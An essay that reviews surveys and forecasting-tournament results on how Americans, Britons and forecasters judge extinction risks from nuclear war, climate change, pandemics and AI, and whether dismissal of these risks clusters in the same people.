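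Others accept the danger for the sake of deterrence, the idea that the threat of retaliation prevents attack. Among Republicans, 54% said that American nuclear weapons made them feel safer, compared with 23% of Democrats. But 57% of Republicans also said that nuclear weapons were making the world more dangerous, so at least 11% of them held both views.

Republicans and Democrats disagree more about nuclear disarmament than about the danger of nuclear war. Among Democrats, 58% supported dismantling all American nuclear weapons, compared with 21% of Republicans. That 37-point gap is nearly twice the gap in concern about living through a nuclear war. The disagreement is partly about who disarms first. Among all Americans, 56% wanted countries to give up their nuclear weapons only if every country did so, 12% wanted them to do so regardless, and 14% wanted them to keep the weapons. Someone who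 opposes American disarmament may therefore fear nuclear war as much as someone who supports it.

The partisan gap in how likely people think nuclear war is may also reflect views of the president. In the 2025 poll, 88% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans had little or no confidence in Donald Trump's ability to make good decisions about nuclear weapons. If views of the president do contribute to the gap, it should shrink or reverse under a Democratic president.

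Pew's surveys show that this happens with other threats. In 2022, under Joe Biden, 62% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans called the condition of the global economy a major threat to the United States. By March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, Democrats were 18 points more likely than Republicans to say so. However, the partisan gap in concern about infectious disease narrowed over the same period, as both parties became less worried.

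For nuclear war, the evidence is too thin to settle the question. In March 2022, also under Biden, 69% of Americans were concerned about personally experiencing a nuclear war, against 65% in 2025, but YouGov's article gives the earlier figure only for the public as a whole. The totals could be similar because neither party's views changed, or because the parties changed places. YouGov does compare the parties' support for dismantling all American nuclear weapons. In September 2016, under Barack Obama, 42% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans supported it. Support had risen in both parties by 2025, and the gap had grown by nine points to 37, but with only a few hundred people from each party in the sample, that growth could be partly chance. Democrats were more supportive of disarmament under presidents of both parties, so the gap did not reverse, but this is weak evidence about which party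 expected a war.

The partisan pattern might change if survey questions named an enemy. In the 2025 poll, 84% of Americans were concerned about North Korea having nuclear weapons and 80% about Russia, but only 49% about the United States. In Sjöberg's small Fresno study, people with hierarchical or individualist views worried more than others about a foreign attack and at least as much about nuclear war. Questions about whether the United States will "get into" a nuclear war draw attention to the respondents' own government, so they may miss some conservatives who would worry about a North Korean missile.

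The sex difference also depends on the question. Earlier research mostly found that women worried more than men about nuclear war. But in the August 2025 poll, 57% of men and 52% of women picked it as a likely cause of extinction, a difference that could be due to chance. In Britain, men have been clearly more likely than women to name nuclear weapons unprompted. Women may worry more about nuclear war without being more likely to see it as the most likely cause of human extinction.

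### Age

Age divides Americans about as sharply as party does on some of these risks, but the pattern across risks is different. In the April 2023 poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over. The age gaps on climate change, asteroids, alien invasion, acts of God and infertility were about as large, but there was no age gap on nuclear weapons or world war. Among adults under 30, 30% thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to die out within a decade, compared with 13% of those 65 or over.

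The pattern reverses for pandemics. Pew found that people aged 65 or over were more likely than those under 30 to call the spread of infectious diseases a major threat, and less likely to say the same of climate change. In the August 2025 poll, older people picked pandemics more often than younger people did, and climate change and AI less often. The surveys of climate and vaccine attitudes found the same split.

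Age therefore strengthens the correlation between concern about some risks and weakens it between others. Older Americans are more likely than younger ones to be unconcerned about both climate change and AI, but also more likely to take pandemics seriously. These effects are small. If the share of adults concerned about each of two risks fell in even steps from 60% in the youngest quarter to 30% in the oldest, age alone would create a correlation of only 0.05 between the two concerns.

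The pattern seems similar for use of AI tools. In 2023, 63% of people who used them at least somewhat often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never did. Non-users were also less concerned about some of the other causes, but the two groups were about equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%). Younger people probably used AI more, so age may explain most of these differences.

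### Outside the United States

*Existential threats*, published by The Elders, a group of retired world leaders, presents an August 2024 survey of 10,659 people in the United States, South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia. Across the five countries, 76% agreed that climate change was a significant threat, 71% said the same of pandemics and 60% of AI. The survey used different wording for nuclear weapons, which 58% considered a source of insecurity. Fewer Americans, 62%, considered climate change a significant threat.

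The Elders did not publish how the answers overlapped, but since 76% of respondents took climate change seriously and 60% took AI seriously, at least 16% must have taken climate change seriously but not AI. They may have heard less about the risks from AI, as 29% of all respondents reported limited or no knowledge of them.

In the summer of 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to type in the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. After weighting the sample to match the population, it estimated that 58% of British adults would name climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and 9% AI. In an earlier British poll, YouGov had people choose from a list, and 17% chose AI. Either few people think of AI without a prompt, or some feel silly naming it.

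Voters for left-wing or liberal parties were more likely to name climate change than voters for the Conservatives or for Reform UK, a party to their right. Reform voters tended to be the most likely to name AI, although their party's manifesto had not mentioned it. The researchers suspect this is an artefact of the question format, like the one in the American list question, because people who do not name climate change have room for a less obvious answer. As in the United States, older people were less likely to name climate change, with odds about a quarter lower for people 20 years older.

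### Beliefs about the end of the world

Some people expect a catastrophe because they believe the world is meant to end. In the August 2025 poll, 19% of Republicans picked a religious apocalypse, compared with 5% of Democrats. *End of world beliefs are common* (Matthew Billet, Cindel White, Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan, 2026, *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*) examines how such beliefs affect reactions to global risks.

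After six pilot studies with 2,079 people, they settled on a scale of 25 statements that measures five facets of belief about the end of the world:

- **Closeness:** how soon the end will come.
- **Human causes:** whether human actions will bring it about.
- **Divine causes:** whether God or another supernatural force will.
- **Personal control:** how much influence people feel they have over it.
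- **Emotional tone:** whether the end will ultimately be good or bad.

The main study surveyed 1,409 American adults, recruited from Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. Nearly a third thought the world would end in their lifetime. Billet told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people meant human extinction by this, some the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and others the physical destruction of the Earth.

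The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five risk categories taken from the World Economic Forum: geopolitical (including nuclear war), societal (including pandemics), technological (including AI), environmental (including climate change) and economic. Participants rated how severe the risks in their category were, how much of the harm they would tolerate and whether they would support extreme action. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), extreme action included spending 10% of national income on the problem, imposing martial law or overthrowing the government.

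*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that people who thought the end was near saw the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme action. People who believed humans would cause the end also saw the risks as more severe, while those who believed in divine causes were less willing to support extreme action. Someone who believes God decides when the world ends can accept that a danger is real but see no point in trying to prevent it, and so for practical purposes dismisses it.

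People who expected the end to be good tolerated more risk but, surprisingly, also supported more extreme action to prevent it. Neither religious fundamentalism nor conspiracist thinking accounted for this. The 2023 poll found some sign of the same calm. About 62% of Americans thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it, so at least a fifth saw that risk without being concerned.

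According to StudyFinds, the five facets together explained about 15% of the variance in perceived severity and 16% of the variance in tolerance. They still predicted people's responses after the researchers controlled for neuroticism and political conservatism. StudyFinds misleadingly compares these figures with the less than 6% explained by conservatism, which is the variance it explained in the end-of-world beliefs themselves, not in perceived risk.

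This design can identify shared predictors. About 280 people rated geopolitical risks and a different 280 rated technological ones, so if belief that the end is near goes with higher ratings in both groups, it is linked to concern about both kinds of risk. But no participant rated more than one category, so the data can't show whether the same people dismiss both nuclear war and AI, or whether some dismiss one and fear the other.

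If the same combination of beliefs explained 15% of the variance in ratings of every category, it would by itself create a correlation of 0.15 between people's ratings of any two. The true correlation could be higher if temperament or a habitual way of answering survey questions added to it, or lower if another trait pushed the two ratings in opposite directions, as age does with climate change and pandemics. Finding out would require asking each person to rate at least two categories, which would make the questionnaire longer.

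The sample also limits the results, because the researchers chose participants for religious variety and the survey covered no religion outside the Abrahamic traditions. A single survey cannot show whether beliefs about the end of the world shape reactions to risk or whether anxious people are prone to both.

### The missing correlations

No published study seems to report how strongly individuals' dismissal, or even concern, correlates across all four risks, though several come close.

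Rethink Priorities tried to calculate from the British answers whether people who named one risk also tended to name the others. This was difficult because the open question allowed only three answers, so a person who feared all four risks had to leave one out and would seem unconcerned about it. The limit also makes people who name one risk less likely to name the others, whatever they think. The researchers corrected for this in two ways, one of which compared the results with 1,000 versions of the data reshuffled to remove any real links. They found no association they considered robust between the main risks, and recommended that future surveys ask people to rate every risk.

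In the first study of *The Longtermism Beliefs Scale* (Syropoulos, Law and colleagues, 2023), 397 Americans rated from 1 to 7 how concerned they were about AI, climate change, man-made pandemics, nuclear war and natural disasters such as volcanic eruptions. The paper reports how each concern correlated with longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future is a moral priority, but not how the concerns correlated with one another. Longtermism was weakly linked to concern about climate change (0.20) and AI (0.14) and not significantly linked to the others. On their own, these two links would produce a correlation of about 0.03 between climate concern and AI concern. In a later study of 903 people, longtermism was linked to greater concern about the other threats but not about AI.

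Syropoulos and colleagues posted their data online, so another researcher could calculate the missing correlations in an afternoon. The sample would be a weakness, because the first study included 193 Democrats and only 68 Republicans, and people recruited from an online work platform may answer questionnaires differently from other Americans.

The Chapman University Survey of American Fears would be a better source. Each year its researchers ask 1,000 to 1,200 Americans how afraid they are of dozens of things. In Chapman University (2024), 55.0% were afraid or very afraid of North Korea using nuclear weapons, 47.7% of global warming and climate change, 46.8% of AI replacing people at work and 41.2% of a new pandemic or epidemic. In Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025), 49.2% feared AI replacing people at work and 41.5% feared climate change affecting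 the place where they live. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change.

These totals cannot show whether the same people were afraid each time, but Chapman University's *What are Americans really afraid of?* explains that the full data sets go to a public archive. Anyone using them would have to check the question wording, because fear of losing one's job to AI is different from fear of losing control of it. Asking dozens of questions in the same format also encourages response style, a tendency to favor certain answers regardless of the question.

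Studies of narrower groups suggest what such a calculation might find. Among 517 young people in the United Kingdom, *Psycho-social factors associated with climate distress, hope and behavioural intentions* reports a correlation of 0.29 between how often they worried about climate change and about COVID-19. Worry about climate change correlated more strongly with worry about politics (0.46), and worry about COVID-19 correlated more strongly with worry about the economy (0.39). *Worry About COVID-19 and Other Extreme Events Amongst Educators in Australia* reports correlations of 0.30 to 0.52 among worries about pandemics, bushfires, extreme weather and incidents such as a suicide. The highest was between bushfires and extreme weather. Both studies measured everyday worry, and neither covered nuclear war or AI.

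Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 185 Americans and 143 people in China to estimate the chance that humanity would die out this century, without naming a cause. The median answer was 5% in the US and 15% in China, a difference that was not statistically significant. About a quarter of each group put the chance below 1%. If their answers were consistent, those people would be unconcerned about extinction from any cause. But they may not be consistent, because many people in the 2023 poll were concerned about a specific cause but not about extinction in general. Only 8% of the Americans thought nothing could be done to reduce the risk, so fatalism was much less common than low estimates.

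Professional and amateur forecasters, a much smaller and more practised group, have estimated the risk from each cause separately. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that forecasters who expected a higher risk of biological catastrophe also tended to expect higher risks from AI and nuclear weapons.

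## Forecasters who estimated several extinction risks

The forecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions about topics such as elections and the price of gold. People who spend months explaining their estimates are less likely than poll respondents to answer carelessly, so if their estimates of different risks are also correlated, carelessness cannot fully explain the correlation.

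### How the tournament worked

Ezra Karger, an economist who runs the institute with Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, describes the design in *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an episode of the 80,000 Hours Podcast. About 500 people applied, and research assistants judged who counted as an expert on AI, nuclear war, biological risks or climate change. Every participant estimated the main risks, including those outside their own field, in four stages:

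1. Each person made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and they revised their forecasts together.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that the two groups had to argue with each other.
4. Each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again.

Teammates voted on who had given the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. The organisers also set money aside to reward accuracy on questions that would have answers by 2024 or 2030. They could not do this for extinction by 2100, so they paid people for correctly predicting what superforecasters and experts would say. In an earlier experiment with 1,500 members of the public, this method improved accuracy about as much as paying for correct forecasts did. But the institute's headline figures are people's own estimates of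 the long-run risks, and nobody was paid for the accuracy of those estimates.

### What the two groups expected

The table shows median estimates for 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The expert figures for AI and nuclear war come from specialists in each risk.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
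| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | about 0.004% |

In percentage points, experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. The ratios were similar, with experts putting the chance of extinction about eight times higher than superforecasters did for AI and about seven times higher for nuclear war. The two groups agreed about natural causes, which Karger takes as evidence that experts are not simply more worried about everything.

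Like the psychometric averages, these medians cannot show whether the same people gave high estimates for every risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, published in July 2023, reports that forecasts of risk were "highly correlated across topics". Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological risks and the use of nuclear weapons. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Karger, said that the pattern extended to climate change.

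The institute's announcement gives no coefficient, so it is hard to say whether the link is stronger than the correlation of about 0.46 between worries about nuclear power, global warming and pollution in Kahan's data. The comparison would also depend on how the correlation was calculated. If 95 forecasters put two risks below 1% and five put both at 20%, the ordinary correlation would be close to 1 even if the two estimates were unrelated among the 95. Ranking the estimates or comparing them by order of magnitude would weight the forecasters more equally.

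People who best predicted other participants' answers gave lower estimates for every source of catastrophe and extinction. This pattern holds whatever the size of the overall correlation.

Forecasters in this group who gave low estimates were usually not dismissing the risks. The median superforecaster saw a 9% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity within a few years, which few people would call negligible. But Karger recalls three superforecasters who declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong and the risks were not serious. They would probably have given low estimates for every risk, so their absence may have made the correlation look weaker than it is among superforecasters generally.

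### Why the estimates might move together

Karger thinks the correlation may reflect a belief about how fragile the world is. Someone who thinks governments cooperate badly in a crisis has reason to worry about pandemics, nuclear war and AI alike. Karger would like to test whether people who fear AI also think the Cold War came closer to nuclear disaster than other people think it did. But Karger says researchers cannot yet tell whether the correlation comes from excessive optimism or pessimism, or from a correct belief that the risks are connected.

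Forecasters might give correlated estimates because they think one risk affects another, even if they have no general attitude to danger. If better AI makes it easier to create a dangerous pathogen, anyone who expects rapid progress in AI should also raise their estimate for pandemics. A war between major powers might lead governments to spend heavily on AI and neglect its dangers, so a higher estimate for war could justify a higher one for AI.

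Experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters on some of the tournament's wider questions about the future and more optimistic on others, according to a post by the institute and Bridget Williams. This suggests that general pessimism doesn't explain the pattern. Experts expected humanity to die out sooner, with a median date of 6261 compared with 15,000. But they expected 55% of people to live under autocracy in 2100, while superforecasters expected 65.5%. They also saw a 12.5% chance of a self-sustaining space colony by then, compared with 3%. AI experts thought there was a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters put the chance at 2% to 3%. Experts seem to have expected larger changes, both good and bad.

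Different methods of reasoning would explain that pattern better than temperament does. People who start from how often something has happened before will give low estimates for any unprecedented disaster. People who give more weight to theoretical arguments will find several such disasters more plausible. Both methods lead to similar estimates for asteroids, because geological and astronomical records show how often large ones hit the Earth. But this agreement does not rule out temperament, since anxious and calm forecasters can look up the same figure.

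The way participants were recruited could also explain why their estimates of different risks are correlated. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters, or about a quarter of all participants, said they had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long treated AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war as priorities. People who learned about several risks from the same community could easily give high estimates for all of them. But for attendance alone to produce a correlation of 0.5 between two estimates, it would have to correlate at about 0.7 with each, which is implausibly high for having been to a meetup. Comparing estimates among participants who had never attended one would show how much of the clustering remains.

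The Forecasting Research Institute kept extinction by pathogens out of the main tournament because it feared spreading dangerous information. Participants instead estimated this risk in one-off surveys at the beginning and end, so they debated these estimates less than those for AI or nuclear war.

### Percentages and odds

Forecasters can show a version of response style, in which people who think the same way about a risk write down very different numbers. Suppose two forecasters both consider extinction by AI, by nuclear war and by a pathogen very unlikely, but one always writes 1% for "very unlikely" and the other writes 0.01%. The first will seem a hundred times more worried about all three risks, and their estimates of the three risks will correlate.

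The institute asked 912 college graduates to estimate extinction risks in two ways. When asked for percentages, they gave a median estimate of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, between the estimates of the superforecasters and the experts. Researchers then showed the same people examples of known probabilities, including a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn becomes US president, and asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than the first estimates.

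The second survey changed both the format and the examples, so it cannot show which mattered more. The examples had some effect. When the researchers removed the lowest ones in a later test, several people chose the lowest number that remained. They may have meant only that the risk was as small as anything on the list.

Percentage estimates are no more trustworthy. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about extinction by AI and put the chance at about 15%. The college graduates' other answers did not fit together well either. Their median date for human extinction was 2500, but their median estimate of the number of people still to be born was nine billion, a total that would be reached by about 2092 at the current rate of about 130 million births a year.

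An employee of the institute argued in the discussion of its announcement that the format should affect experienced forecasters less, because they use probabilities more often and had mostly thought about these risks before. When Karger spoke to the podcast in 2024, the researchers had not repeated the test with experts or superforecasters. If they did, changes in the ranking of forecasters would matter more for clustering than the fall in the estimates, because a format that divided everyone's estimates by 1,000 would leave the same people at the top and bottom.

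### Why neither side moved

Four months of argument should have brought forecasters closer together if they had based their estimates mainly on evidence about each risk. On extinction by AI, the experts' median fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. This halved the gap in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Some of the change may reflect who stayed, since 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters left before the end.

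Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future, where they wouldn't soon be proved wrong. The people most worried about AI gave especially extreme long-run forecasts but not short-run ones, and they overestimated how worried others were. People who gave low estimates could also favor confirming evidence freely, since their forecasts for 2100 won't be tested soon either.

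Participants who commented on the announcement gave more mundane explanations. One spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time the details had faded from memory. Another thought written comment threads were a poor way to settle such complex questions and would have preferred calls.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 in a follow-up study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which gave people more time and brought them together by video. It paired 11 "AI skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, with 11 people concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other effective altruists had recommended the concerned group. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median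 estimate of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Many participants said they had changed their minds for reasons other than the other side's arguments.

Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap, and disagreement about the next few years explains little of it. The participants looked for "cruxes", questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair's estimates. The sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1%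 to 1%.

The sceptics doubted an early AI catastrophe more than the danger itself, and the two groups' estimates were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform humans at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low wellbeing, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. Many of the sceptics also considered their own estimates worryingly high.

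Some of the reasons for these dates applied beyond AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of humans had driven many large mammals to extinction. A reader of the report objected that the concerned participants might trust long arguments only when the subject is AI. The organisers had chosen people for their views on AI, so a fair test would also require asking both groups about pandemics and nuclear war.

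Personality may also matter. The sceptics met deadlines more often and answered emails more readily, which suggests they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. The institute wants to study both traits.

### Which forecasters were right

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The college graduates did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. On average, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, which assumed either that nothing would change or that current trends would continue.

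The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by then, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across that result and three standard tests of AI, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

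Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, where they overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 320,000 from the superforecasters and 600,000 from the experts. The experts' readiness to expect large changes made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

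Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with estimates of any long-term risk. So far, the results don't favor people who fear every catastrophe over people who fear none, or the reverse. This outcome was likely from the start, because people who disagreed about extinction by AI had made similar short-term forecasts. More of the questions will have answers in 2030.

### How far the result applies to the public

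None of Karger's explanations for the correlation involves political party. Estimates of different risks can therefore cluster because of general beliefs about how the world works, though the tournament doesn't rule out politics as a cause of some of those beliefs. The participants were also unusual in volunteering to argue about extinction for months, and they did so just before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made AI an everyday topic.

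In the tournament, people who gave low estimates of AI risk were more confident that regulation or collective action would keep dangerous systems out of use. Trust in governments to deal with threats could therefore lead a forecaster to give low estimates for several of them. Beliefs about government may work the other way among the public, since voters who dislike what governments would do about those threats have a motive to dismiss them.

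## Who dismisses AI risk and the reasons they give

Americans who dismiss climate change tend to be conservative, individualist and distrustful of scientists, and in many surveys they are more often men. If the same people also dismissed AI risk, we would expect those who dismiss it to share these traits. So far only being male predicts dismissal of AI risk with any regularity, and people who distrust science seem less likely to dismiss it.

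### Values and AI before ChatGPT

O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, tested worldviews first. They surveyed 3,524 US adults and 425 students finishing a graduate course in AI, most of whom already had technical jobs. The survey took place in spring 2021, about 18 months before ChatGPT's release, when few people had knowingly used AI. Respondents said how much they and society would benefit from AI, and whether they wanted people to use it, manage it carefully and have the government regulate it. They answered the same questions about six applications: predictive policing, automated work, medical diagnosis, self-driving cars, personalised content and autonomous weapons.

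The researchers adapted Kahan's questions on individualism and egalitarianism, and added scales for general risk aversion and "techno-skepticism", meaning discomfort with new technology and suspicion of its makers. Individualists were more supportive of using AI, as they are of most technologies. But egalitarians, who usually see more danger in new technologies, were also more supportive, as were risk-averse people. The researchers suggest that egalitarians may expect automated systems to weaken hierarchies they dislike. Another possibility is that some people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content, which would raise their scores on several values and on support for AI.

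Of the four values, only techno-skepticism lowered support, and the way it was measured nearly guaranteed that result. One statement in the measure was that technology "has become dangerous and unmanageable", and anyone who agrees with that is unlikely to welcome AI.

People who expected to benefit from AI were much more likely to support its use, but only slightly more likely to want it managed or regulated. Adding the four values to the model raised the explained variance in support for careful management from 9% to 24%, and in support for regulation from 8% to 20%. The explained variance in support for use rose only from 46% to 47%, because the model already included expected benefits.

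Conservatives saw less benefit in AI than liberals did and were less supportive of using it, except for predictive policing and autonomous weapons, where they were more supportive. Like climate dismissers, they were also less supportive of government regulation, but they did not share climate dismissers' confidence in the technology. People with higher incomes and people in cities were more enthusiastic about AI and more supportive of regulation. The students supported using AI more than the public did, by 1.17 points on a five-point scale, but the two groups supported regulation equally.

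The survey had no question about catastrophe. A person who opposes using AI may fear it or may think it useless, so these results only suggest which values might lead people to dismiss the risk.

### Party, trust and sex after ChatGPT

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 US adults in May 2024. Respondents rated their concern about eight possible results of AI on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 4.45. With other traits held constant, the researchers found these links with concern:

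| Trait | Difference in concern |
|---|---|
| Being female | +0.27 |
| Belief that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | +0.22 |
| Belief that Silicon Valley should be free to innovate | −0.17 |
| Trust in science | −0.17 |
| Use of an AI tool such as ChatGPT | −0.26 |
| Being Republican | +0.03 (not significant) |
| Being a Democrat | −0.01 (not significant) |

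The figures for beliefs and trust are for each one-point increase on a seven-point scale. The finding on AI use seems to conflict with YouGov's 2023 poll, in which AI users were more concerned than others about AI ending humanity. Age may explain that result, and Palm and colleagues did not include age in their model. The two surveys also covered different dangers. Palm and colleagues asked about fake photos and audio clips meant to influence an election, phone scams, robot carers and conscious robots, but not extinction. Using a chatbot may make such applications seem less alarming without making extinction seem impossible.

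A more recent survey, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), questioned 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that 14.4% thought AI would be "not at all" or "mostly not" risky for society.

| Group | Share who saw little or no risk to society |
|---|---|
| Democrats | 14.7% |
| Independents | 13.3% |
| Republicans | 15.7% |
| Men | 17.4% |
| Women | 11.9% |
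| Low regard for science | 11.3% |
| Moderate regard for science | 14.4% |
| High regard for science | 17.5% |

Republicans and Democrats differed by one percentage point in dismissing AI risk, while conservatives and liberals differed by 40 points in dismissing climate change in the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey. If the two parties were equal in size, a one-point gap would mean a correlation of only about 0.01 between party and dismissing AI risk. Party could therefore create almost no overlap between those who dismiss AI risk and those who dismiss climate change, however strongly it predicted climate views.

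The parties differ somewhat more on other questions. Rethink Priorities' *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence wave 2*, a survey of about 5,600 adults in early 2025, found that Democrats worried more about AI than Republicans, with independents in between. But in a Pew Research Center survey in June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The parties' positions on AI have also shifted since 2021, so these gaps are unlikely to be permanent.

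People with a high regard for science were more likely to see little risk in AI, whereas people who distrust scientists are more likely to dismiss climate change. This should reduce the overlap between the two groups. But the questions mostly measured optimism about science. Palm and colleagues asked whether science can overcome almost any problem or creates new ones, and Eom and colleagues combined trust in science with confidence that it benefits society. Neither team asked whether respondents trusted the scientists who warn about AI, and people who do might be more worried.

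Women were more concerned than men about AI in all three studies that compared them, as they usually are about pollution and nuclear power. The difference is too small to explain much of the overlap between people who dismiss different risks. The 5.5-point gap in the 2025 survey by Eom and colleagues corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08 between sex and dismissing AI risk.

### Overlap among AI dangers

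People who dismiss one AI catastrophe tend to dismiss others. In October 2023 Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 396 registered US voters and 118 AI researchers about 18 dangers from AI. Respondents rated how likely each was within "the next decade or two" and how much impact it would have. The paper gives these correlations between ratings of impact:

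| Pair of dangers | Voters | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover of governments and collapse of civilisation | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| AI takeover of governments and human extinction | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Terrorist attacks with weapons of mass destruction and with AI weapons | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Terrorist attacks with weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled cyberattacks | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The weapons of mass destruction were biological or chemical weapons that terrorists had developed with AI. The researchers grouped risks with correlations above 0.5 into clusters, and put these attacks in a "misuse" cluster, separate from takeover, collapse and extinction. They don't report the correlations between the two clusters, but the separation suggests that most were below 0.5. Someone who dismisses an AI takeover may therefore still fear a terrorist attack with an engineered virus.

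The impact ratings are a poor measure of dismissal, because almost everyone should rate human extinction as catastrophic if it happened. Anyone who gave it a low impact rating was probably thinking about its likelihood or answering carelessly. The likelihood ratings are more useful, and those for takeover, collapse and extinction clustered similarly among voters and researchers. Voters also linked these dangers to financial meltdown and conflict between countries, which researchers treated as more separate. Respondents set 36 sliders that all started at zero, so individual habits in using them probably raised all the correlations.

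Voters rated AI risks as more likely and higher in impact than researchers did, and more of them wanted to slow AI development. However, only about 1.5% of the 8,000 researchers invited took part, and people with strong views about AI risk may have been more willing to answer.

### People who rejected the 2023 statement

The 2023 statement on AI extinction risk is a more direct test of whether the same people dismiss every risk, because it ranks AI extinction risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a priority. Rethink Priorities put the statement to 2,407 Americans in June 2023 and estimated that 59% of US adults agreed with it and 26% disagreed.

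At least half of those who disagreed still allowed some chance of extinction by AI before 2100, since only an estimated 13% of Americans put the chance at exactly zero. The median estimate was 15% and the most common was about 1%. An earlier survey by the same organisation offered verbal answers instead of percentages, and 66% chose "not at all likely". The share of Americans who seem to dismiss extinction by AI therefore ranges from an eighth to two-thirds, depending on the question.

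In a follow-up, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities showed the statement to a new sample of 1,101 Americans and asked why they agreed or disagreed. It sorted the answers of the 342 who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one reason.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
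| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common reason people gave for dismissing AI risk was that something else mattered more, often climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They rejected the warning about AI because they took another catastrophe seriously, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the same people dismiss all these risks.

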